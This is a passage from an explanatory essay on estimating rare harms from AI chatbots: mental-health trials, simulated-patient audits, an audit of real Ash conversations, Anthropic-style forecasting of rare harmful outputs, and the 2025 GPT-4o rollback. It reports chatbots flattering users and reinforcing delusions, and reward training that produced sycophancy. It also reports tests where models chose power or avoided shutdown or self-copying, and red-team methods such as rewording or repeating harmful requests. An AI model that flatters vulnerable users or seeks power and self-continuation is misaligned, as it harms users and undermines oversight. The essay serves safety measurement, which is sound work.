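If a trial with 106 users sees no serious harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.8% on the observed rate. If staff prevented nine in ten harms, the upper bound on $h$, the rate without staff intervention, is 28%. Measuring $a$, the share of harms that staff prevent, would require leaving some patients unprotected.

Publishing the counts of interventions is useful because they provide some of this missing information. Staff stepped in 13 times to correct what the chatbot wrote. They also made 15 safety interventions, which mostly seem to have concerned what participants wrote, and someone with depression may have suicidal thoughts whatever the chatbot says. In an ordinary app, however, those participants might have had only the chatbot to respond to them.

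The review found that only a few studies had a human monitoring people's use of the chatbot. One of these studied Limbic Care, which Britain's National Health Service used alongside group therapy. Most studies reported no human monitoring during use. An absence of reported harm is much less informative in those studies, because nobody may have been looking for it.

### Who was missing from the trial

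Suppose that 0.07% of a chatbot's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A service with 100 million weekly users would have 70,000 such people every week. The chance that a random group of 106 users includes at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0007)^{106}\approx7\%$$

The trial's main phase lasted four weeks, which could raise the chance of including at least one such user. The chance stays at 7% if the same people show signs every week, but rises to about 26% if different people do each week. For a 95% chance in a single week, researchers would need a group of about 4,300.

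A trial that includes such a person reveals a failure only if the chatbot also responds badly. If it responds badly to one in ten such people, a group of 106 has a 0.7% chance of revealing the problem in one week.

Trial recruits aren't a random group, either. According to Decentrialz's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, a copy of the trial's registration, the researchers excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder (the illness in which mania occurs) or active psychosis. They therefore deliberately excluded many of the people in this example. But everyone in the trial had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, so the 106 recruits included far more relevant cases for those conditions than 106 random chatbot users would.

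Other trials have the same gap. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off at least one automatic safety alert, but none needed a phone call from a clinician. The researchers had excluded people at higher risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, and note that the workload could be different if such people were included.

### Behaviour when nobody is watching

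People also use self-guided mental health tools much less in everyday life than in studies, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026). Therabot's users got a daily reminder, knew that researchers were studying them, and spent an average of about six hours in total with the app. Their results are weak evidence about people who open it twice and give up, or who talk to a chatbot for six hours a day.

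Most people who turn to AI for support use general-purpose chatbots rather than specialised apps, and no clinician reads their conversations. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 13 to 17 million American adults use these chatbots for their mental health.

Researchers can't leave a manic person alone with a faulty chatbot to see what happens, but they can simulate that person with software. Many studies of mental-health chatbots involve no patients. *TherapyProbe* (2026) cites a finding that 77% of studies of chatbots built on language models had only tested them with scripted scenarios. These tests typically grade a single reply, so they miss harm that develops over a whole conversation.

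### SIM-VAIL: thirty simulated users

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, looked for this kind of harm with a system called SIM-VAIL. The name refers to "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which replies that each seem supportive gradually make a person's problem worse. For example, agreeing with a frightened user may be kind, but it can also strengthen a delusion.

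Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, played the users. Psychiatrists on the research team helped write 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities with six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The aims included getting a belief confirmed, getting help with a risky plan and growing dependent on the chatbot. The simulated user had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure while staying in character, but was not allowed to ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.

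Each of the 30 users held three conversations with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns each. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged the conversations, scoring each from 1 to 10 on 39 scales, 13 of which concerned mental health. These covered failures such as reinforcing false beliefs, encouraging dependence, glamorising illness and responding poorly to self-harm.

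Chatbots behaved most concerningly with users who had psychosis or mania, and least with users who had OCD. Their behaviour was much less concerning with simulated healthy adults who had the same six aims, so the aims alone don't explain the results. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, and GPT-5 came next at 3.02.

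The ranking deserves some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the simulated user and one of the chatbots under test, and another Claude model was the judge. Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated Claude's test with GPT-5 as user and judge, and Claude's score rose to 1.9. They argue that this rules out favouritism as the reason for Claude's lead, since 1.9 is still below GPT-5's 3.02. But GPT-5 got that score with the original Claude user and judge, so the two scores come from different tests. They would need to run all nine chatbots with the new user and judge to find out whether favouritism explains the lead.

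### Did the harm build up?

Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania and psychosis. The four typical patterns were risk that stayed low, rose gradually, appeared early and persisted, or rose and then fell.

A test that graded only the first reply would have missed the gradual increase. However, the simulated user was trying to provoke a failure and could push harder with every turn, so some of the increase may have come from the user rather than the chatbot.

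The researchers ran two experiments on the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more. In one, they rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer and generated the chatbot's reply again. The new replies were much less concerning, which confirms that the user's pressure mattered. In the other, they kept the user's message and replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores averaged about 0.4 points lower than in the original conversation.

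So a bad reply does make later ones worse, as DeepMind had found with offensive replies from Gopher. But the effect is small, at 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and a developer who fixed one bad reply would still have most of the problem.

Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't include every kind of patient. That is reasonable for the kinds of failure that exist, but real users may encounter less harm than the study found, since most of them aren't trying to make the chatbot fail. The team also tested the models directly, without the extra instructions and safety filters that consumer products may have.

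### Simulated therapy for alcohol problems

Steenstra and colleagues simulated a whole course of treatment for alcohol use disorder. They created 15 simulated patients from five types that an earlier study had identified among 1,484 people with alcohol dependence. Each type appeared at three stages: not intending to change, thinking about changing, and already trying to change.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played all of the patients. Before each reply, it worked through five steps:

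1. Interpret the therapist's message in the light of the patient's beliefs.
2. Update ten feelings and attitudes, such as hopelessness and craving, on scales from 1 to 5.
3. Write down why they changed.
4. Choose a way of coping, such as changing the subject.
5. Write the patient's reply.

After each session, a language model wrote a diary of the patient's following week. It also decided whether anything bad had happened, such as a relapse, a suicide attempt or the patient leaving treatment, and how much the patient blamed the therapist.

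There were six "therapists". One was ChatGPT with almost no instructions, and another was the popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI. Two more were ChatGPT and Gemini with detailed instructions for motivational interviewing, a method that helps people find their own reasons to change. The fifth was a deliberately cruel AI, and the sixth was a US government self-help booklet that the patient read in instalments.

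Each therapist had 30 courses of treatment, and more of these were for the more common types of patient. The researchers planned 720 sessions, four for each course, but only 369 took place because many simulated patients dropped out or died. The cruel AI lost all 30 patients after one session, which shows that the simulation could at least detect terrible therapy. The table gives the results for the other five therapists.

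| Simulated therapist | Harmful events | Suicides | Severe psychological crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, few instructions | 217 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini, motivational interviewing | 262 | 1 | 2 |
| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, motivational interviewing | 362 | 1 | 12 |
| Self-help booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

Using the transcripts, Steenstra and colleagues traced the severe crises mainly to co-rumination, in which two people keep going over a problem without moving towards a solution. In one Character.AI session, a patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine. The chatbot took up the metaphor and kept suggesting ways to feel along the walls, while the patient explained why each would fail and ended by denying that they existed at all. Many of the chatbot's messages would look patient and encouraging if graded individually.

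The totals are much harder to believe. The booklet came out worst, with 489 harmful events in 30 simulated courses of treatment, or about 16 per reader in at most four weeks. Four of its 30 simulated readers died by suicide. A standard booklet about drinking can't plausibly be that dangerous, so the simulation probably produced far too many disasters whatever the therapist did. A language model that has to write about a troubled patient's week, and is given a list of possible disasters, may tend to include them.

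The comparison between therapists still has some value, because the same exaggeration applied to all of them. But I would not use these figures to estimate how often any chatbot harms people.

### Checking the simulations against people

Both teams asked people whether their simulations were realistic. In SIM-VAIL's check, the larger of the two, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, each with one user message and one reply. They rated the user messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% clearly artificial.

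The doctors' ratings of the chatbots' behaviour had a correlation of 0.49 with the automated judge's. This sounds poor, but the correlation between two doctors was only 0.41. If one doctor's rating is a noisy measure of what doctors in general think, and the errors are independent, a standard correction estimates the judge's correlation with that general opinion:

$$\frac{0.49}{\sqrt{0.41}}\approx0.77$$

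The judge was therefore a decent substitute for one of these doctors, but the doctors may not have been the right people to imitate. Ten of the 27 gave a specialty, and none of the ten was a psychiatrist. They also saw only single exchanges, so their ratings can't confirm that harm built up over a conversation. A psychiatrist scored a third of the full conversations and agreed well with the judge, but he was the study's first author.

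Steenstra and colleagues asked nine people, six professionals and three graduate students, to review 30 sessions. The reviewers rated the patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5 on average. One thought a patient sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie", while others saw their own clients in the patients. The harmful events and diaries were rated highest, at 4.27.

That high mark doesn't make the totals reliable. A clinician can find one relapse believable, but would need to know how often patients relapse in general to notice that the simulation contains too many.

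In another check, the simulated patients filled in standard clinical questionnaires, and their answers closely matched the traits the researchers had given them, with a correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness. Since each patient's instructions already included its hopelessness score, this mainly shows that Gemini could follow instructions.

Steenstra and colleagues also calculated that 30 courses per therapist were enough, because more would barely have narrowed their margins of error. For some measures with no events, they calculated that one course was enough. But by the rule of three, seeing no events in 30 courses rules out only rates above about 10%.

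### Four test sets, 100 tries each

An alternative to simulating patients is to read real conversations. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, after running it through four published test sets.

The tests covered suicide questions of varying severity, requests for harmful content, plainly unsafe requests, and longer conversations that disguised what the user wanted. The researchers also ran them on three OpenAI models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and repeated every input 100 times. They made about 66,000 runs from roughly 120 scripted messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged most of the replies.

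Repeating each input many times gives a good estimate of its elicitation probability. For example, GPT-5.1 directly answered one suicide question in the most dangerous category 81% of the time, but almost never directly answered the others in that category. A study that asked each question once would have had a 19% chance of missing that direct answer. Repetition doesn't improve coverage, however, because the 66,000 runs used only 120 different messages.

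In the headline results, Ash produced harmful content in 8.4% of replies about eating disorders, compared with 54.0% for the general-purpose models. For replies about substance use, the rates were 9.9% and 45.0%.

Ash answered questions about suicide directly 11% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 54% of the time. The paper's abstract includes these figures in its comparison of "enabling or harmful content", but a direct answer isn't always harmful. Clinicians had rated each question in this test set by risk.

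| Clinicians' risk rating | GPT-5, direct answers | Ash, direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 5% |
| Medium | 62% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 answered every very-low-risk question directly, which may be what a user needs. The medium-risk group even includes a person with suicidal thoughts asking for advice. On the most dangerous questions, there was no real difference between GPT-5 and Ash. Ash had a clear advantage only in the high-risk group, and its overall rate of direct answers was low partly because it didn't answer harmless questions.

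### 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues then took 10,000 real Ash conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. The users had agreed to this use of their data, and the researchers removed identifying details from the transcripts before working with them.

Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot itself can direct a user to a crisis line. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and, if it confirms a risk of suicide, shows a banner with crisis resources.

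The researchers used an automated judge to check every conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the judge flagged a conversation and the classifier hadn't, two psychologists read it and decided whether the risk was real and whether Ash had offered crisis resources. A third settled any disagreement.

They found no case in which a user at risk of suicide failed to get crisis resources. In three of the 20,000 conversations (0.015%), all involving self-harm without suicidal intent, the user did not get them. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.044%.

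Most of those 20,000 conversations had nothing to do with self-harm, so Ash could not have failed in this way in them. The paper also reports the three cases as 0.38% of the conversations that the judge flagged, which implies that it flagged about 790. This rate is more informative, and it is 25 times the rate across all 20,000 conversations.

### What the psychologists didn't see

Both rates depend on the automated judge. If someone described their distress so indirectly that the judge and the classifier both missed it, no psychologist read the conversation. The two programs could easily share this weakness, since both look for risk in what users write. Stamatis and colleagues rightly call their figure a lower bound.

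The bound is also looser for December. In the September batch, a conversation qualified for review if the judge flagged it in at least one of its four readings, but the December batch required at least three. If an ambiguous conversation had a 50% chance of being flagged in each reading, it would have a 94% chance of qualifying under the September rule and a 31% chance under the December rule.

A random sample of unflagged conversations would have been a useful check on the judge. But even if psychologists had read 1,000 of them and found nothing, the judge could still have missed almost 60 cases among the roughly 19,200 conversations it passed. Confirming a failure rate as low as the reported one would mean reading nearly all of those conversations.

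The audit also counted a conversation as safe if the user got crisis resources. That is an important minimum, but a chatbot can show a crisis line and still spend the next hour agreeing with the user that everything is hopeless. The audit didn't measure this kind of harm, which the two simulations tested for, or users' health, which the Therabot trial measured.

### Why the two failure rates don't compare

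Stamatis and colleagues point out that Ash failed far more often on the suicide and self-harm tests than in real use, and they argue for continuous monitoring instead of certification by fixed tests. Monitoring is a good idea, but the difference between the rates is weak evidence for it, because the tests and real use also differed in almost every other way.

| | Test sets | Audit of real use |
|---|---|---|
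| Inputs | Scripted messages about risky subjects | All kinds of conversations |
| System | The chatbot alone | The chatbot, classifier and banner |
| What counts as failure | A direct answer or harmful content | Real risk, but no crisis resources |
| Ash's failure rate for suicide and self-harm | 0.4% to 11.27% | 0.015% |

The missing safeguards are the easiest of these differences to fix. The researchers could run the same scripted messages through the complete product to see how many failures the classifier and banner would have caught. They could also apply the audit's definition of failure to the test replies. A gap would have to remain after both steps to show that the test messages were unlike what people write.

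Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which has an interest in showing that its product is safer than its test scores suggest. One of the two academics, Matteo Malgaroli of New York University, was the corresponding author of an earlier pilot with the company, in which Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users without a control group. These ties don't make the counts wrong, and often only the company itself can obtain 20,000 of its users' conversations. But an outside team should repeat the work, because the same people built the product, chose the definition of failure and set the threshold for review.

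Even a perfect audit of this kind happens after deployment. By the time anyone checked, three people had written to Ash about self-harm and received no crisis resources.

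## Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Before release, a developer has tests but no real conversations to audit. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small test can predict failures that did not occur in it. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tried their method on the company's models.

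The method estimates each input's elicitation probability, the chance that it draws a harmful reply, rather than only recording whether a single reply was harmful. Two inputs that both drew a refusal may differ a thousandfold in this probability. If the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as more inputs are tested, a developer can extrapolate to the number of inputs expected after release.

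### Three measures of risk

Suppose that users send $n$ queries, and that query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$. Jones and colleagues define three risks.

The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries:

$$\max_{1\le i\le n} p_i$$

The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold $\tau$:

$$\Pr(p>\tau)$$

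With $\tau$ at 50%, the behaviour frequency counts the queries that produce the harmful behaviour more often than not. This differs from the failure rate in use, which is the average of $p$ over real conversations. A query with a 40% chance of producing the harmful behaviour adds to the failure rate but doesn't count towards the behaviour frequency.

The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful reply if the model answers each query once:

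$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query causes harm, can be high even if no single query is likely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-50,000 chance of causing harm, the aggregate risk is 86%, although the worst-query risk is only 0.002%.

All three depend on $Q(n)$, the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues use $Q(n)$ as the forecast of the worst-query risk. For the behaviour frequency, they find the $n'$ at which $Q(n')=\tau$ and forecast $1/n'$. For the aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary queries and the forecast for rare queries with higher probabilities.

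### A straight line through ten points

A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough value for $Q(1{,}000)$ but none for $Q(100{,}000)$. To get one, Jones and colleagues first turn each elicitation probability into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with $p$, from −1.93 at a probability of 0.1% to 0.37 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. It has no upper limit, so a line drawn through the scores can continue indefinitely without implying a probability above 100%.

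Let $S(\psi)$ be the survival probability, the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that among the highest scores its logarithm falls in a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

with $a$ negative. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$, the upper tail is approximately

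$$S(\psi)\approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

and taking logarithms gives a line with $a=-1/\beta$ and $b=\mu/\beta$. Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel type partly by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink during training. That is a reason to try the line, not a proof that the scores must follow it.

They fit $a$ and $b$ by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. At the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, $S$ equals $1/n$, so

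$$-\ln n=a\psi_n+b\qquad\text{and}\qquad \psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

(Their printed formula has a minus sign in front of $b$, apparently a slip.) Converting the score back to a probability gives

$$-\ln Q(n)=e^{-\psi_n}=C\,n^{-k},\qquad C=e^{b/a},\quad k=-\frac1a$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks $-\ln Q$ by the same proportion.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability $p$ of 0.1%, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1%. This tenfold increase in queries reduces $-\ln p$ by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase will also reduce it by a third.

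| Queries | $-\ln p$ | Score | Worst query's elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% |

On the same line, the behaviour frequency for a 10% threshold is about one query in 51,000. A developer who saw only refusals in the test would have had no evidence of such queries.

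### Up to 100,000 queries per substance

Jones and colleagues chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each. DeepMind used the same approach on Gopher. Jones and colleagues discarded queries that contained the key word of the answer, since an attacker who knew it would have less need to ask. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both (before Anthropic trained them as assistants).

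Estimating a small elicitation probability by sampling takes thousands of replies per query. In most of the tests, the researchers avoided this by choosing one harmful sentence and calculating the model's probability of writing exactly that sentence. This takes only a single pass because the model already computes a probability for each token. The method excludes every other wording of the same fact, and it makes most of the probabilities tiny.

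The researchers split the queries into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, used the test sets to forecast results for the deployment sets, and compared the forecasts with the actual results. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores rather than only the top ten. The errors in this table are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

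| Forecast of harmful information | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

In the best-known result, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings for worst-query risk, 72% did. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method usually forecasts well but is sometimes badly wrong, and a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be wrong.

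The straight-line forecast's average error for worst-query risk fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline's hardly improved. The straight-line forecast also underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they could lead a developer to release a model that needs more work.

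A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to what a developer wants to know. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies to each query and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that no query would be worse than the worst in the test. When the worst query produced the key word in less than 50% of replies in the test but more than 50% in deployment, the forecast also exceeded 50% three-quarters of the time. But searching for a key word is a crude way to judge replies, because a refusal can contain the word too.

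### Power-seeking answers and the choice of attacker

Researchers can use the same method when nobody is attacking the model. Companies that build on a model give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, such as "you are a patient medical assistant". Some system prompts might make the model behave worse. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and used them to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 107 two-option questions. In 41 of the questions, one option gave the model more power. In the rest, one option gave it a chance to avoid being switched off or to copy itself elsewhere.

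The forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives only this comparison. Forecasts matter most for questions where no system prompt in the test made the bad answer more likely than the other answer. On those questions, the average error was 0.14 for the forecast and 0.18 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions. A model's choice between two printed options may also be a poor guide to what it does with real tools.

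Forecasts can also help a red team decide whether to spend its budget on many attacks from a cheap model or a few from a better one. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. They used a small sample from each to forecast which would find the worse query on the same budget. The forecast picked the right model in 63% of 223 settings, while always picking the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the two models' actual results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. In one case, Sonnet's attacks were stronger and improved faster as more were generated, but the forecast correctly favoured ten times as many from Haiku.

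### When the line bends

Anthropic's summary compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and estimating how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows a weakness of the method, perhaps unintentionally, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and shallow readings don't reveal it.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines how such forecasts go wrong. One source of error is which queries happen to end up in the test. With ten points, this chance variation makes the forecast too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The tail can also curve, and if the scores climb faster than the line, the forecast is too low.

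The most troublesome error comes from a kind of input too rare to appear in the test. In the same invented example, suppose one query in 20,000 uses an odd phrasing that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 5% chance of including one, so the developer would probably still forecast a worst-query risk of 13% for 100,000 queries. But those 100,000 would contain about five of the odd queries, and the true risk would be at least 50%. No formula applied to the ten highest test scores can correct for this, because none of those scores came from that kind of query.

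Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, with 250 test prompts and 2,050 held back, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The researchers split the prompts at random, so a change in what users ask can't explain the result. The test used only one measure of harm, but its prompts came from people. Jones and colleagues had used queries that a single model wrote from a single set of instructions, and those queries may well have a smoother tail than real use does.

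One remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, researchers repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set standing in for deployment, measured the forecast's error and adjusted the model to reduce it. To stop the model from becoming predictable by becoming worse, they allowed only adjustments that lowered an input's risk. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared error of the forecasts fell by a factor of about 60. On toxic prompts, the typical improvement was a factor of about 3. The training set presumably has to contain some of the rare inputs that cause failures, so a developer would still have to find them.

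Another problem is that Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a longer forecast would have meant generating millions of queries. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. That is twice as far on a logarithmic plot as anything they checked, although they argue that reaching billions takes only slightly more extrapolation on such a plot. A billion queries are also much more likely than a million to include rare kinds of input that the test missed.

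### Cheaper ways to measure a tiny probability

Before the Anthropic study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addressed the narrower problem of estimating how often a model's most likely next token is one particular token when the inputs come from a known distribution. For very rare tokens, random sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

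Later researchers worked on whole replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, replaced the exact-sentence shortcut with importance sampling, which Jones and colleagues had suggested as a next step. They made an unsafe version of the target model by altering its internal calculations, sampled replies from that version, and corrected for the change. If the target writes reply $y$ with probability $P(y)$, the unsafe version writes it with probability $U(y)$, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, then

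$$p=\sum_y P(y)\,h(y)=\sum_y U(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{U(y)}\,h(y)$$

so the average of $h(y)P(y)/U(y)$ over the unsafe version's replies estimates the target's elicitation probability. Suppose that the target writes a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in ten. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the reply appears about 50 times. Each appearance counts for only a thousandth, and the estimate comes out at 1 in 10,000. Sampling the target 500 times would probably have produced nothing. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the direct method, but an outsider can't do this with a closed model, because it requires the parameters.

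They also asked five small open models 313 plainly harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely token, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. Part of that rise may come from errors by the judge, which has more chances to mislabel a harmless answer as harmful over 10,000 samples.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that approaches a rare event in steps and uses only a model's replies, so it works on closed models too. A tester might start with random prompts, keep the tenth that produce the worst replies, generate variations that are at least as bad, and keep the worst tenth of those. If 30% of the next set reach the target, the estimated probability is $0.1\times0.1\times0.3$, or 0.3%. With as few as 200 prompts,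 the researchers estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write extremely long replies. However, their prompts were strings of tokens chosen with random numbers, and they warn that the results are for comparing models and don't estimate how common the behaviour is in use.

The best estimator depends partly on how serious overestimates and underestimates are. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several estimators on tiny models with up to four layers. Their own method mostly performed best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method that tends to guess too high could perform best. By that standard, a developer deciding whether to release a model can tolerate the upward bias in Anthropic's forecasts, though it would waste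 effort if every false alarm led to months of repairs.

### Users who rephrase, repeat and adapt

Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to disguise it. For one question, the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand with the worst rewording. Even a precise estimate for one wording can therefore greatly understate the risk from other wordings of the same question.

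They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst results in the other 70%, with good accuracy. This was an easy test, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and the random split would have put versions of the same question in both.

An attacker can also send the same request again and again. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the share of harmful requests that will succeed at least once in $N$ tries from a smaller number, $n$. They assume that the requests' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $A_n$ is the share that succeeded within $n$ tries, then

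$$A_N\approx1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac nN\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how many requests have a very low chance of success. If half of the requests have succeeded after 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 80% will have succeeded after 1,000. Feng and colleagues' forecasts from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found an attack that did worse than another on the first try and better from the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single tries can be wrong about a persistent attacker.

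*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same distribution and explains why fitting a straight line to success rates from a few tries often fails. The points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The dominant pattern can also change as the number of tries grows. Anthropic's line has similar weaknesses, since the ten highest scores in one test are not independent either.

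Both methods treat each attempt as independent, with the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who read the last refusal and change their approach. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt and that deployment queries come from the same source as the test. But the people who attacked Anthropic's models in 2022 and those who attacked the agents in 2025 did adapt. Ordinary users also try new things once they learn what a model can do.

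Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using real queries. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability so far and estimate how long it will be before a query exceeds a dangerous level. The test set would then reflect what people currently ask, but the developer would have to measure elicitation probabilities on live traffic and know in advance which behaviour to look for.

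## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

A developer can forecast a rare failure only if it knows which behaviour to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with a fault that none of its pre-release tests measured. The fault wasn't rare, and users complained about it within days.

The fault was *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good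 business idea. ChatGPT answered that it had potential. The same readiness to agree is more dangerous when the user is suicidal or delusional.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company had decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a quick, partial fix. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and the longer account on 2 May. The short explanation put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

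The rollback solved only part of the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version that OpenAI restored. The company would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding if it had gone back further.

### How the training went wrong

OpenAI updates a chatbot by training it on good example replies and then applying reinforcement learning with a combination of reward signals. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it.

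The April update combined several changes, partly to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first account, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

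A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.7. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$, the total rewards are

$$R_{\text{honest}}=0.6(1-w)+0.5w\qquad R_{\text{flattering}}=0.5(1-w)+0.7w$$

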